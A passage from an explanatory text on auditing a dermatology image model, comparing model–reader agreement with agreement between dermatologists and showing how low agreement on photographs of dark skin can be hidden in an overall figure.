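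If each reader's labels are kept separate, an auditor can compare how often the model agrees with each reader to how often the readers agree with each other. Suppose two dermatologists agree on whether an atypical network is present in 71% of photographs. A model that agrees with each of them about 71% of the time does as well as a colleague would. If it agrees only 60% of the time, the disagreement between readers doesn't explain the shortfall. Under the earlier assumptions, a perfect model would agree with each dermatologist 82% of the time.

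Overall agreement can be high even when agreement is seriously low for a small group. If readers agree on 90% of 900 photographs of light skin and 60% of 100 photographs of dark skin, overall agreement is still 87%. The figure for dark skin would also be uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the vendor may need to collect more photographs of dark skin than would be proportional to that group's share of patients. Li and colleagues recommend reporting, for every feature, how the odds of a label differ by skin tone within the same disease.

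Even a large, blinded panel can't report redness that the photographs don't show. To find out how often the photographs fail to show redness, the auditor would need labels from clinicians who examined some of the patients in person.
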